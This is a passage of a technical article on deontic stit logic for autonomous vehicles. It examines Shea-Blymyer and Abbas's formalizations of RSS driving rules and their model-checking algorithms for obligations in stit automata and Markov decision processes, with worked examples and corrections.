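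- ⊙[α cstit: ¬φ]. The car ought to ensure that there is no collision.
- ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]. The car ought to ensure that it does not deliberately bring about a collision.

The second formula expresses a duty to refrain. It uses dstit, so it concerns only collisions that were not already inevitable.

When a collision is unavoidable, the duty to ensure no collision lapses, since ought implies can. The duty to refrain from deliberately causing a collision still holds, but trivially, because nothing the car does counts as deliberately causing an inevitable collision. The 2020 paper describes the duty to ensure no collision as remaining in force although the car cannot meet it. The 2021 paper corrects this and treats the duty's automatic disappearance as an advantage of the formula. The earlier description does fit the case where an engineer requires the model to have this obligation at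 every moment. No model in which a collision can become unavoidable meets that requirement.

Unavoidable collisions are rare. In ordinary traffic, most actions neither guarantee a collision nor exclude one, and here the choice of formula matters more:

| Situation | Ought to ensure no collision | Ought to refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Every best action excludes a collision | holds | holds |
| Some best action leaves a collision possible, but none guarantees it | fails | holds |
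| Some best action guarantees a collision that was avoidable | fails | fails |
| A collision is unavoidable | fails | holds |

The second row shows how little the duty to refrain requires. A car that drives two metres behind a lorry at full speed does not guarantee a collision, because the lorry may never brake. If the car's values make this its best action, it still has the duty to refrain, and it meets that duty while tailgating. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas regard this permissiveness as an advantage over long horizons, where hardly any present action can rule out all future collisions. They leave collision avoidance to a faster, lower-level controller, so the obligation does not contribute to safety in their design. EAU offers a middle course, since a designer can bound the probability of a collision, for example with P≤0.01.

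RSS deals with the same difficulty by assuming a limit on how hard the car ahead can brake. A car that keeps its 34 metres and responds as prescribed will not hit the car ahead if that car brakes no harder than 8 m/s². If the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s², the required gap grows to 39 metres. In a DAU model, a single history in which the car ahead brakes harder than assumed and a crash follows breaks the guarantee. The duty to ensure no collision therefore depends on which histories the modeller puts into the tree.

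### Conditional obligation

Many traffic rules apply only under a condition. DAU writes "given B, α ought to see to it that A" as ⊙([α cstit: A]/B) and defines it in three steps:

1. Keep the actions that contain at least one history on which B holds.
2. Compare these actions by dominance, counting only the histories on which B holds.
3. The conditional obligation holds if every action that comes out best guarantees A.

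Step 1 asks only that B be possible under an action, because chance and other agents often prevent a car from guaranteeing it.

Suppose that a car is driving behind a van that may brake at the next moment. The car can follow closely or keep its distance, and the outcomes have these values:

| | Van brakes | Van does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Car follows closely | 2 | 10 |
| Car keeps its distance | 7 | 8 |

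Neither action dominates the other, so the car has no unconditional obligation to keep its distance. Given that the van brakes, only the values 2 and 7 matter, so the car ought to keep its distance.

This differs from the ordinary conditional "if the van brakes, then the car ought to keep its distance". On a history where the van brakes, the ordinary conditional is false, because its first half is true and the car has no such unconditional obligation. On a history where the van does not brake, the ordinary conditional is true whatever one puts in its second half. Even "if the van brakes, then the car ought to ram it" comes out true there. The conditional obligation gives the same answer on every history: given braking, the car ought to keep its distance, and it has no obligation to ram the van. (The 2021 paper prints the ordinary conditional with the condition itself as the content of the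 obligation. This is evidently a slip, since the 2020 paper has A in that place.)

The example also shows that such obligations are of limited use to a car that cannot predict the van's behaviour. Given that the van does not brake, the car ought to follow closely. Both conditional obligations hold at the same moment, so the car can infer from them only that its decision depends on what the van does.

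An engineer might try to use B to express the RSS assumption that the car ahead brakes no harder than 8 m/s². This fails under the 2021 definition because, although step 2 excludes the histories on which B is false, step 3 requires the best action to guarantee A on all its histories, including those with harder braking. The engineer can instead put the assumption in the content of the obligation, as in ⊙[α cstit: B → ¬φ]. An action that commits the car to the RSS response guarantees this content, because B → ¬φ is true whenever B is false.

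### Cutting in

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) translate rule 2 as an obligation for the car to ensure □(ψ ∨ ψᵣ → ¬ψᵣ), where ψ is a cut-in that is not reckless and ψᵣ is a reckless one. This means that whenever the car cuts in, it does not do so recklessly. The formula is equivalent to the shorter □¬ψᵣ, "the car never cuts in recklessly", so what the rule forbids depends entirely on the definition of "reckless". RSS defines it using minimum distances between cars.

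The 2020 paper has ∀□ where the later version has □. The ∀ means "on every history through this moment", including histories on which the car chooses a different action. The car would then have the obligation only if no available action could ever lead to a reckless cut-in, and in that case the rule is unnecessary.

### Right of way

For rule 3, let p mean that car α drives through the stretch of road where paths cross, and let G mean that all the other cars give it the right of way. A car takes the right of way if p is true and G is not. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first consider the obvious translation, in which every car ought to ensure that it does not take the right of way:

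⊙[α cstit: ¬p ∨ G].

They reject it because of a short proof about obligations of the form "A or B". Suppose that α ought to ensure A or B, and that A is false on every history through the moment.

- By the definition of the ought, every history in every best action satisfies A or B.
- No history satisfies A.
- So every history in every best action satisfies B, which means that α ought to ensure B.

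If the car skids on a wet road and cannot stop, "the car does not proceed" is false on every history. An obligation to ensure "the car does not proceed or everybody yields" then becomes an obligation to ensure that everybody yields, even though the car has no control over the others.

Ought implies can in DAU, so a skidding car that cannot make the others yield has no duty to do so. The original obligation therefore lapses during the skid. An engineer who insists that the rule hold at every moment is making an unreasonable demand, because only a model in which skidding cars can force others to yield would pass.

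The repaired version uses a statement g, "α has been granted the right of way", and requires

⊙[α cstit: □(¬g → ¬p)].

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe this as a more passive attitude, in which a car without the right of way does not pass. But "if not g, then not p" is equivalent to "not p or g", so the same proof applies, and a car that is bound to proceed therefore ought to ensure that it has been granted the right of way. The repair works only if g stands for something other than the consent of the other drivers. But g cannot simply stand for a green light, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use rule 3 for the case where a car with a green light must brake for one stuck in the junction.

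A duty not to take the right of way deliberately would excuse the skidding car. While the other cars can still yield, none of the skidding car's actions guarantees that they won't yield, and once they can't, the outcome is inevitable. Unfortunately, the same reasoning also excuses a car that barges in and hopes the others will brake.

A prohibition alone would also let every car wait at the junction for ever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a group obligation, that all the cars together ought to ensure that one of them gets the right of way. A group acts through joint actions, each of which combines one action from every member. Here is a junction with two cars:

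| | Blue waits | Blue goes |
|---|---|---|
| Red waits | 2 | 10 |
| Red goes | 10 | 0 |

For the red car, going is better than waiting if the blue car waits and worse if the blue car goes, so neither action dominates and the red car has no obligation to do either. The same holds for the blue car. But the pair has two best joint actions, both worth 10, and each guarantees that exactly one car goes. The pair therefore ought to ensure that exactly one car goes, although neither car is individually obligated to go or to wait. The logic does not determine which car goes.

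Group obligation also handles the skid better. If the red car cannot wait, the remaining joint actions are worth 10 and 0, and the pair ought to ensure that the blue car yields. The pair can do this because the blue car belongs to it. In this example the blue car also has an individual duty to wait, so the burden falls on the driver who still has a choice. An engineer who models only one car, with all other traffic as part of its surroundings, cannot express the group's obligation at all. (Some plain-text copies of the 2021 formula show a universal quantifier in place of the sign for "or". Read that way, every car would get the right of way at once.)

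### Permission to drive assertively

In DAU, an action is permitted when there is no contrary obligation, which logicians call weak permission. Formally, P[α cstit: A] is short for ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬A]. It holds whenever at least one best action contains at least one history on which A is true. For example, if a car's best action carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash, the car has weak permission to crash.

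Placing dstit inside the permission gives the stronger reading. Whether an action guarantees A does not depend on which of its histories comes about, so P[α cstit: [α dstit: A]] holds exactly if some best action guarantees A and A was not inevitable. This is close to the ability to ensure A that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention in explaining permission. The car with the tiny crash risk has no permission to crash in this sense. Of the two translations of rule 1, the duty to ensure no collision is the denial of weak permission to collide, and the duty to refrain is the denial of the stronger permission.

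In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote the sixth rule as an obligation: given that the car wants to change lanes, it ought to refrain from deliberately waiting for the right of way. In 2021 they changed it to a permission, so that a car may still drive conservatively if its values favour that. The permission fits the source better, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to always waiting for a perfect gap, but do not forbid a car to wait for one.

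The 2021 formula is

P([α cstit: ¬[α dstit: χ]]/w),

where w means that the car wants to change lanes and χ that it stays out of the other lane until the car there has given it the right of way. Despite the dstit inside it, this is a weak claim. It holds if some best action fails to guarantee that the car waits. It also holds if the car has no choice but to wait, for instance because a barrier separates the lanes, since waiting is then inevitable and so not deliberate. A car boxed in by concrete would have permission to drive assertively. To express that the car may actually move in early, a designer would have to write P([α cstit: [α dstit: ¬χ]]/w), which requires a best action that guarantees the early move.

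This is also hard to reconcile with rule 3, which forbids the car to proceed whenever g is false, because an assertive car proceeds without having waited for g. The car can satisfy both only by moving in at the very moment the other driver gives way, which is not especially assertive. In RSS, a merging car without priority may go as long as the other car can stop in time. Rule 3 therefore needs a statement meaning "the other car can stop in time", and the sixth rule needs a separate one meaning "the other car has made room". An assertive car goes when the other car can stop in time but has not yet made room, and a formalization that uses g for both statements cannot represent this.

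The 2020 paper also tries to infer what a model must look like if the car has both obligations. According to its proposition, every best action contains a history that violates rule 3. This contradicts the definition of the ought, under which the car has the obligation only if every best action guarantees that the rule is followed. The later paper drops the proposition from its treatment of RSS.

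### Accidents between other cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious criticism of RSS is that it allows a car to facilitate accidents between others. In one of their examples, a car brakes repeatedly, the car behind it does the same, and a third car hits the second. In the other, a car swerves across two lanes and startles a nearby driver, who collides with someone else.

Let φ now stand for such an accident. The argument runs as follows:

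1. A car that deliberately sees to it that φ satisfies [α dstit: φ].
2. A car refrains from this if it satisfies [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]].
3. RSS makes a car responsible only for accidents between itself and others, so it allows the car to refrain from refraining.
4. Refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing.
5. So RSS allows the car to see to it that φ.

Step 4 is a theorem from Horty, which one can verify by separating the actions that guarantee an avoidable accident from the rest. If there are such actions, the car refrains by taking any other action, so it can refrain from refraining only by taking one that guarantees the accident. If there are none, the car can neither refrain nor refrain from refraining. The theorem concerns a car that could have refrained, so it does not imply that a car brings about the accident when it fails to refrain only because it never had the power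 to bring the accident about.

Step 3 is much weaker. The evidence cited for it is two remarks in the RSS paper about "star-shape calculations", which explain that a car works out a separate limit on its acceleration for each other car and then obeys the strictest. This reduces computation and prevents contradictory demands. Neither remark mentions blame. Elsewhere the RSS paper sets the goal that a car should never be part of the cause of an accident. It limits how hard a car may brake when the car behind is too close, which is relevant to the first example, and its rule on reckless cut-ins is relevant to the second. It also discusses an accident of the disputed kind, in which a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle and the car behind it, which could not see the obstacle, crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the car that swerved is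 to blame, but they do not say that the swerve is permitted.

Using dstit raises a separate difficulty, because [α dstit: φ] requires that the car's action *guarantee* the accident, and braking or swerving rarely does. The driver behind may brake gently, or the third driver may have left enough room. If even one history without the accident is possible, the car has not seen to it that the accident happens. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that φ is an accident the car can facilitate, but their formula covers only accidents it can guarantee. Even if RSS did allow refraining from refraining, the argument would not apply to either of their examples.

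Facilitation is more naturally described in terms of probability. Suppose that repeated braking raises the chance of a pile-up behind the car from 0.1 to 4 per cent. No formula with dstit can express this increase, but a designer working in EAU could check whether the car's rewards oblige it to keep the chance below one per cent.

The underlying worry remains despite these objections. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows RSS, so a facilitated accident requires somebody else to break the rules, such as a third driver who follows too closely. Roads with human drivers will have many such rule-breakers. Hasuo reads RSS as implying that a vehicle is not responsible for an accident as long as it respects the five principles. None of the five explicitly requires a car to avoid setting off a crash between two others.

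Mobileye does not appear to have closed this gap. *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023), published by the company, lists the same five rules with slightly different wording and has no rule about accidents between other road users. RSS remains in use, and Mobileye's *AV Safety* page still listed it among the company's technologies in 2026. In May 2026 Mobileye announced that the testing organisation TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for SAE Level 4, at which a car drives itself without human supervision under specified conditions.

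## Checking a controller without probabilities

Engineers usually describe a controller as a finite set of states with transitions between them, but DAU requires an infinite tree of moments. To check whether a highway controller has obligations like those in the RSS rules, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas defined a finite model, without probabilities, that unfolds into a stit tree. They wrote an algorithm that works on the finite model alone.

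### Stit automata

A stit automaton consists of:

- a finite set of states, one of them the initial state, with labels such as "on highway" or "collision"
- a finite set of actions
- transitions, each of which leads from one state, under one action, to a next state
- a number for each transition, called its weight
- an accumulation function λ, which turns the infinite sequence of weights along a run into one value.

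(The definition also includes a set of final states, which the algorithm does not use.)

An action can have several transitions from the same state, and the automaton does not determine which one occurs. The automaton unfolds into a tree as an MDP does, and λ assigns each history its value.

Different actions in the same state must not lead to the same next state. Otherwise, two histories could belong to different actions and still share the next moment, which stit logic rules out. So if a polite merge and a rude merge both end on the highway, the model needs two highway states.

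### Three ways to value a run

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give three examples of an accumulation function. The minimum is the smallest weight on the run. The discounted sum is the same as for an MDP, with weights in place of rewards. The long-run average is the limit of the average of the first n weights as n grows, or the lower limit if that average keeps oscillating.

Suppose that each weight is a time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would collide if both carried on as they are. Two invented runs show how much the choice of function matters:

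| Weights along the run | Minimum | Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, then 5 for ever | 2 | 48.3 | 5 |
| 4 for ever | 4 | 40 | 4 |

The minimum depends only on the smallest margin in a run, so it ranks the steady run higher. The other two functions rank the run with the near miss higher, because the car keeps a larger margin afterwards. By choosing among these functions, a designer decides whether later caution can make up for a near miss.

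Simply adding the weights would not work, because if they are all positive, every run has an infinite value and every future is ideal. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) called this a comforting thought of little use for modelling the real world.

### When the past matters

A controller usually reaches a state in the middle of a run, but the algorithm treats that state as the root of a new tree. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that this does not change the obligations for the discounted sum or the long-run average. A discounted past leaves the order of the histories unchanged, as in EAU, and a finite past does not affect a long-run average. An engineer can therefore check each state once, regardless of when the car reaches it.

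The proof does not cover the minimum, and the result fails there. Suppose a car can either keep its distance, which keeps it at least 4 seconds from a collision for the rest of the run, or tailgate, which brings it down to 2 seconds. If we count only the run from now on, the values are 4 and 2, so the car ought to keep its distance. But if we count the whole run and the car has already come within 1 second of a collision, every history through the present moment has the value 1. Both actions then count as best, and the car no longer has a duty to keep its distance.

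An earlier low value can also create an obligation. If one action leads to histories worth 2 and 6 and another leads to histories worth 4 and 8, neither dominates. An earlier low of 4 caps the value of every history at 4. The first action's histories are then worth 2 and 4 and the second's are both worth 4, so the second action dominates.

With the minimum, the algorithm determines what the car ought to do if its earlier weights are ignored. That may well be what the designer wants, since the car should still keep its distance after a near miss. A designer who wants the past to count can add the lowest weight so far to each state. The enlarged automaton is still finite because the original has only finitely many weights.

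### The algorithm

Given an automaton and a content A, the algorithm determines whether the agent ought, in the initial state, to see to it that A:

1. For each action K available in the initial state, build an automaton whose runs are exactly the original runs that begin with K.
2. Compute the value ℓ of its worst run and the value u of its best run.
3. Discard K if some other action has a worst run that is better than K's best run, that is, if ℓ′ > u.
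4. For each remaining action, use a CTL* model checker to test whether every run that begins with it satisfies A.
5. Report that the agent has the obligation if all these tests succeed.

In step 1, the algorithm must remove the other actions from the initial state only at the beginning of a run, because the run may come back to that state later and must then have all its options again. The algorithm therefore joins a copy of the automaton without those actions to a complete one. A run begins in the pruned copy and crosses into the complete one if it returns to the initial state.

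The content of the obligation can be a CTL* formula, a statement [α dstit: φ], or the negation of such a statement. For [α dstit: φ], step 4 requires that every run beginning with K satisfy φ and that some run of the original automaton violate φ, because an agent does not deliberately ensure φ if φ is inevitable. To check a permission, one checks the obligation to ensure the opposite and reverses the answer.

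How the algorithm finds the best and worst runs depends on λ. When λ is the minimum weight along a run, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider only runs that follow a path without repetitions into a loop and then repeat that loop forever. There are finitely many of these, and they suffice because every other run has the same lowest weight as one of them. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas took the best value to be the largest weight of any reachable transition, which can be too high. If a car must take a transition of weight 2 to reach a loop of weight 9, its best run is worth 2, but the 2020 method gives 9.

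For the discounted sum, the algorithm converts the automaton into an MDP without chance, in which a single chooser picks every transition, including those the environment actually controls. Value iteration then finds the best run. To find the worst run, one negates all the weights, finds the best run again, and negates the resulting value. The 2021 paper gives no procedure for the long-run average, but the best value in that case is the highest average weight of any loop the agent can reach.

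### What the car may do later

Imagine a car behind a lorry that chooses once how to drive for a whole stretch of road. The values are again lowest times to collision, in seconds:

| First action | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Follow closely | 1 | 3 |
| Drop back | 4 | 6 |
| Overtake | 2 | 8 |

The worst run after dropping back (4) is better than the best run after following closely (3), so the algorithm discards following closely. The intervals for dropping back and overtaking overlap, so it keeps both actions. Neither involves tailgating, so the car ought to see to it that it does not tailgate. It has no duty to stay in its lane, because overtaking takes it out of the lane.

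If the car can instead choose again at every step, it can begin by dropping back or overtaking and tailgate afterwards, so the worst run after every first action has a value of 1. No action is dominated any more, and the car no longer has a duty not to tailgate. The algorithm is correct here because DAU counts the agent's own later mistakes as possible outcomes of its present action.

With the long-run average, the intervals may not distinguish between actions at all. If the automaton can get from every state to every other state, every first action leaves the same loops within reach, so all actions have the same interval and all count as best. A discounted sum may not separate the actions either. With weights from 0 to 10 and γ = 0.9, an unrestricted future adds anything from 0 to 90, so a difference of at most 10 in the first step cannot separate the intervals. In practice the algorithm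 finds obligations mainly where an action permanently rules out some futures, such as taking an exit or crashing.

### Dominated actions that survive

The interval test in step 3 is adequate if there is one agent and no two bounds coincide. With several agents it can keep an action that DAU excludes. Suppose that two cars approach a junction, and that the values are as follows:

| | Other car waits | Other car goes |
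|---|---|---|
| Car brakes early | 10 | 1 |
| Car brakes late | 9 | 0 |

Braking early is better whatever the other car does, so it dominates and the car ought to brake early. But the two actions' intervals, [1, 10] and [0, 9], overlap, so the algorithm keeps both actions and returns no duty to brake early. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do not report this result; it is calculated here from the definitions.

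Shea-Blymyer and Abbas model several cars as a product of their automata, with joint actions for all the cars, and state that the algorithm also applies to this product. It does apply to the duties of the whole group, where no outside agents remain. But to find one car's duties, the engineer has to group the joint actions by what that car does, and the problem of overlapping intervals then arises. In their 2020 correctness proof, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas equate dominance with the comparison of intervals and do not mention the other agents' choices. Yet the definition in the same paper compares actions separately for each combination of those choices, and Shea-Blymyer repeated that definition in his survey. To fix the problem, the engineer can compute a separate interval for each combination of the car's action and the others' simultaneous choices, then compare the car's actions only where the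 others' choices are the same, 10 with 9 and 1 with 0.

Ties cause a similar error even with a single agent. If braking leads only to histories worth 4, and coasting leads to histories worth 2 and 4, then braking dominates, because its worst history is at least as good as the best from coasting and the reverse is not true. The algorithm fails to discard coasting because 4 is not greater than 4. Ties like this are likely when designers use small whole numbers as weights. To fix this, the algorithm should discard an action when ℓ′ ≥ u, except where all four bounds are equal.

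Both errors leave the algorithm with too many candidate actions, never too few. The obligations it reports therefore hold, but it may miss others. It misses no permissions, but it may report false ones. In the junction example, it would report that the car may brake late, although this is not permitted under DAU. A designer should therefore be more suspicious of a reported permission than of a reported obligation.

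### Conditional obligations

For an obligation that applies only given B, the algorithm ranks the actions by the histories on which B holds. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas require B to have a finite horizon, meaning that B's truth value must be settled after some fixed number of steps τ. "The van brakes at the next moment" has a horizon of one step.

For each action, the algorithm lists every opening of τ steps that begins with that action and satisfies B. For each opening, it builds an automaton that follows the opening and then behaves like the original. It computes each action's best and worst values over these automata, discards dominated actions as before, and tests whether every remaining action guarantees A. This test covers all runs of each remaining action, including those on which B is false, as the definition requires.

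In the earlier example of the car behind a van, each action has one opening on which the van brakes. The algorithm compares 2 with 7, and keeping a distance is the only action left. The method that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas sketched in 2020 would have failed here because it accepted only best actions that guarantee both A and B, and neither of the car's actions can guarantee that the van brakes.

The 2021 pseudocode seems to combine the openings incorrectly. It correctly sets an action's upper bound to the largest of the openings' upper bounds, but it also sets the lower bound to the largest of the lower bounds. The lower bound must be the smallest, because the definition compares every B-history of one action with every B-history of the other. Suppose one action has two openings, with values in [1, 3] and [6, 8], and another has a single opening, with values in [4, 5]. The correct intervals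 are [1, 8] and [4, 5], so the algorithm should keep both actions. Using the largest lower bound changes the first interval to [6, 8], and the algorithm wrongly discards the second action. The car then appears to have every duty that the first action alone would give it.

Unlike the errors in the interval test, this one can produce obligations that do not exist. It may be only a slip in the pseudocode. The source code that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas released would show which bound the program computes. As written, the routine for listing the openings also stops after finding one, although its stated output is the whole set.

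### The highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented both algorithms in Python and used nuXmv, an existing model checker, for the CTL* checks. They tested the program on a controller for automated highways that Alain Girault published in 2004. The controller lets a car merge onto a highway, cruise and exit. If all cars use it, no collisions occur, and every car either completes its manoeuvre or safely drops out into a state called *doNotEnter*. A higher-level planner decides when to enter or exit.

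The stit automaton adds a collision state that the car can reach from almost anywhere, since a reckless driver without the controller could hit it at any time. It satisfied all three of the missions that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote for it in CTL*:

- There is a future in which the car gets onto the highway.
- There is a future in which it reaches the exit lane within four steps.
- There is a future in which it never collides.

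These are modest requirements. A car that crashed on all but one of its possible runs could still satisfy all three.

For the obligations and permissions, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also built a modified automaton. In it, the car can merge in a "civil" way, after which it always yields to later traffic, or in an "uncivil" way that leaves it free not to yield. The modified automaton also adds a second car, which normally drives to avoid a collision. A crash happens only if the first car does not yield and the second drives aggressively. They then changed the weights of this automaton and checked some of the formulas again. In the table, *passEntry* is the state in which the car passes a highway entry.

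| Formula | Original automaton | Modified automaton | Modified, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought never to collide | fails except in *doNotEnter* | fails at the start, holds where no collision is reachable | not reported |
| Ought not to collide at the next step | fails except in *doNotEnter* | holds at *passEntry* | fails at *passEntry* |
| May exit early | holds at the start | fails on the highway after a civil merge | not reported |
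| May refrain from deliberately waiting for right of way | holds at *passEntry*, trivially | fails at *passEntry* | holds at *passEntry* |
| May deliberately not wait for right of way | fails at *passEntry* | fails at *passEntry* | holds at *passEntry* |

#### Collisions

In the original automaton, every action allows at least one history with a collision, so no action guarantees that the car never collides. Since ought implies can, the car has no obligation to guarantee this, whatever the weights are, but that does not mean it prefers to crash.

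Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tried a conditional version: given that there is never a collision, the car ought to see to it that there is never a collision. This fails too, although it sounds like a tautology, because the condition affects only how the actions rank, and none of them guarantees a run without a collision. This verdict follows directly from the definition, since the condition "never" has no finite horizon and the conditional algorithm as stated does not cover it. They conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the group of cars.

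They explain the failure of the duty not to collide at the next step in the same way, by saying that another car might hit this one whatever it does. This fits poorly with their automaton, in which a separate action called *collide* leads to the collision state. Only one action may lead from a given state to a given next state, so if there is a single collision state, every other action guarantees that the car will not crash at the next step. The duty would then fail only if *collide* were undominated, which depends on the weights. If any action might end in a crash, the automaton needs a separate copy of the collision state for each action. This objection applies less to the verdict on never colliding, since a crash stays possible at later steps.

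In the modified automaton, the duty not to collide at the next step holds at *passEntry* even though a collision is possible there. The transition for yielding has such a high weight that yielding is the only best action, and yielding rules out a collision. Even so, the car has no duty at the start to ensure that it never collides. Presumably some best first action leads to states in which the car could later refuse to yield, and DAU does not assume that the car will then do as it ought.

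The high weight may be partly due to the interval test. Suppose that yielding is worth 5 if the second car drives normally and 3 if it is aggressive, while refusing to yield is worth 4 and −10 in those cases. Yielding dominates because it is better in both cases. But the intervals [3, 5] and [−10, 4] overlap, so a designer who relies on the test would have to raise the weight for yielding further before the test showed a duty to yield.

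#### Leaving early

An ambulance may sometimes need to leave the highway early, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked whether the car is permitted to reach the exit lane within four steps. This permission requires only that some best action leave the outcome possible. In the original automaton, it holds wherever the exit lane is close enough to reach in the given number of steps. It gives an ambulance crew little assurance, because the car may still crash or stay on the highway. From the start, no action guarantees an exit within four steps, so the stronger permission to deliberately ensure an early exit would fail.

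The weights of the modified automaton can remove even the weak permission. After a civil merge, they make "civil cruise" the only best action, and its best histories spend at least one more moment on the highway, so a car that could leave at the next step is not permitted to. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this an ethically difficult position, because the preference for defensive driving overrides an exit that might be urgent. The designer would have to give early exits a higher value when the car is on an emergency call, which requires a state that represents the emergency.

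#### Assertive driving

The sixth RSS rule permits the car to refrain from deliberately waiting. The check here omits the rule's condition that the car wants to change lanes. The permission holds in the original automaton only because the car waits until it receives the right of way in every run from *passEntry*. Like the car boxed in by a barrier, this car has no assertive action, and the permission would hold under any choice of weights. The stronger permission, to deliberately not wait, fails because no action guarantees that the car proceeds without the right of way.

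In the modified automaton, the car can refuse to yield, so waiting becomes a choice. With the first set of weights, yielding is the only best action, the car is obliged to wait deliberately, and both permissions fail. With the new weights, refusing to yield is one of the best actions, and both permissions hold. But refusing can end in a collision if the second car is aggressive, so the car is no longer obliged to avoid a collision at the next step.

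The states and transitions are the same under both sets of weights, so the weights alone cause the reversal. The conflict between assertiveness and safety, however, comes from the structure of the model. Refusing to yield is the car's only alternative to waiting and the only action that can lead to a crash. If the automaton had another action, such as moving in only while the second car can still stop, the car could have both permission to drive assertively and a duty not to collide.

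## What it means for a stochastic policy to satisfy an obligation

Girault's highway car had no duty to avoid collisions, because every action left some collision possible, however unlikely. EAU gets around this by putting a probability bound into the content of the obligation, as in P≤0.01 [◇crashed]. But a crash has no definite probability in an MDP until something settles how the agent chooses its actions. Asking whether a policy "satisfies an obligation" can therefore mean three things:

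- Does this policy make the content true? The answer depends on the policy and the transition probabilities. The rewards are irrelevant.
- Does the MDP have the obligation? The answer depends on the best actions or policies, and so on the rewards. The agent's actual behaviour is irrelevant.
- Does the agent meet the obligations it has? The answer depends on both, because the MDP must have the obligation and the agent's own policy must make its content true.

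A policy can make a formula false without violating an obligation. The car that tosses a coin at every step and overtakes the lorry on heads eventually crashes with probability 0.03, so its policy makes P≤0.01 [◇crashed] false. With the original rewards, however, the car has no obligation to make this formula true. A model checker that receives only a policy and a formula cannot detect this, because the obligation depends on the rewards.

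### Unfolding a decision process

An MDP unfolds into a tree whose root is a moment for the initial state. Each moment has a next moment for every action available there and every state that the action can lead to, with the transition probability written on the branch. The tree continues this way without end.

In the lorry example, overtaking at the root leads to the moment *clear* with probability 0.97 and to the moment *crashed* with probability 0.03. Staying leads with probability 1 to another moment at which the car is still behind the lorry and has the same choice. The action "stay" at the root contains infinitely many histories, because the car may overtake after any number of further steps, with either result, or may never overtake.

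In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas identified a moment with a state and a time, which does not always produce a tree. The car can be in the clear lane at time 2 because it overtook at once or because it waited one step first, so the moment (*clear*, 2) would have two pasts. Different actions from one moment could also share a next moment, which stit logic forbids. In their later example of a delivery drone in high wind, each action succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise sends the drone in one of the other directions, so "up" and "left" can lead to the same cell. A moment must therefore record the whole path so far, including the actions. The modeller then does not need the duplicate states that a stit automaton requires.

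Model checkers already work with such paths. The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) defines a policy as assigning an action to every finite path of states and actions. Such a policy can choose differently on different visits to the same state, as a strategy in a stit tree can. Most policies in this line of work depend only on the current state.

The numbers on the branches are probabilities conditional on the action. At the root of the lorry tree they are 0.97, 0.03 and 1, which add up to 2, so they do not yet form a probability distribution. The probabilities at each moment add up to 1 only after a policy has settled every choice.

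### The one-step check

In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gave an algorithm for one-step obligations, those of the form ⊗[α cstit: φ], where φ is a PCTL formula. It works as follows:

1. Use value iteration to find the best actions in the current state.
2. For each best action K, build a model in which K is the only action available at the first moment. Leave all later choices as they were.
3. Test φ in each of these models with PRISM, an existing probabilistic model checker.
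4. Report the obligation if φ holds in all of them.

Each restricted model is still an MDP, because the agent has choices to make after its first action. A probability bound must therefore hold whatever the agent does next, even if it chooses foolishly.

Suppose *crashed* carries a penalty of 100 per step, so that the car's optimal policy is to stay behind the lorry forever. This policy never leads to a crash. But the car has no one-step obligation to ensure P≤0.01 [◇crashed], because the restricted model fixes only the first "stay", and a car that overtakes at the second step crashes with probability 0.03. The car does have a one-step obligation to keep the probability of a crash *at the next moment* below one per cent.

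With the original rewards, the car ought to ensure P≥0.95 [◇clear] even in the one-step sense, because its best first action is to overtake, after which it has no choices that could violate the bound. One-step obligations are thus informative about the near future and about actions that cannot be undone, but not very informative about the long-run behaviour of an agent that keeps making choices.

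Step 2 is easy to get wrong. If the program removes "overtake" from the state *behind* on every visit, instead of only the first, the car can never overtake and the one-step check for P≤0.01 [◇crashed] wrongly succeeds. The program should add a separate copy of the starting state, as in the algorithm for stit automata.

Negated bounds can also mislead. With the costly crash, ¬P≤0.6 [◇clear] looks like a demand to reach the clear lane with a probability above 0.6. In the restricted model, P≤0.6 [◇clear] is false because the car could overtake later and succeed with probability 0.97. Its negation is therefore true, and the check reports an obligation, although the car's optimal policy never reaches the clear lane. This result means only that the car could still reach the clear lane with a probability above 0.6. Requiring it to do so takes the formula P>0.6 [◇clear], which fails the check.

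### The strategic check

A reinforcement learning agent normally follows one policy for its whole run, so a designer usually wants to know what the policy as a whole ensures. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added strategic obligations to EAU in 2024 for this purpose, following a similar notion in Horty's book.

A strategy is optimal if each of its actions is a best action at the moment it is taken. Agent α has a strategic obligation at moment m to ensure A, written ⊗[α s-stit: A], if every optimal strategy, followed from m onwards, allows only histories on which A holds. Without the ⊗, [α s-stit: A] is a claim about ability, meaning that some strategy ensures A and allows the current history.

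The check for a strategic obligation with content φ has three steps:

1. Use value iteration to find an optimal policy.
2. Delete every action that this policy does not take.
3. Test φ on what remains with Storm, another probabilistic model checker.

After step 2, each state has one action left, so the MDP has become a Markov chain and every event has a single probability. When crashing carries a high penalty, the check deletes "overtake", so the car stays behind the lorry forever and its crash probability is 0. The car therefore has a strategic obligation to ensure P≤0.01 [◇crashed], which it did not have in the one-step sense. Deleting "overtake" from every visit to the state is correct here because the optimal policy never overtakes.

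If the content is a plain bound, every one-step obligation is also a strategic obligation, because a bound that holds under every continuation of the best first action also holds under the optimal one. This can fail for negated bounds. For example, the car with the heavily penalized crash has the one-step obligation to ensure ¬P≤0.6 [◇clear] but not the strategic one, because its optimal policy reaches the clear lane with probability 0.

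### Five histories, two verdicts

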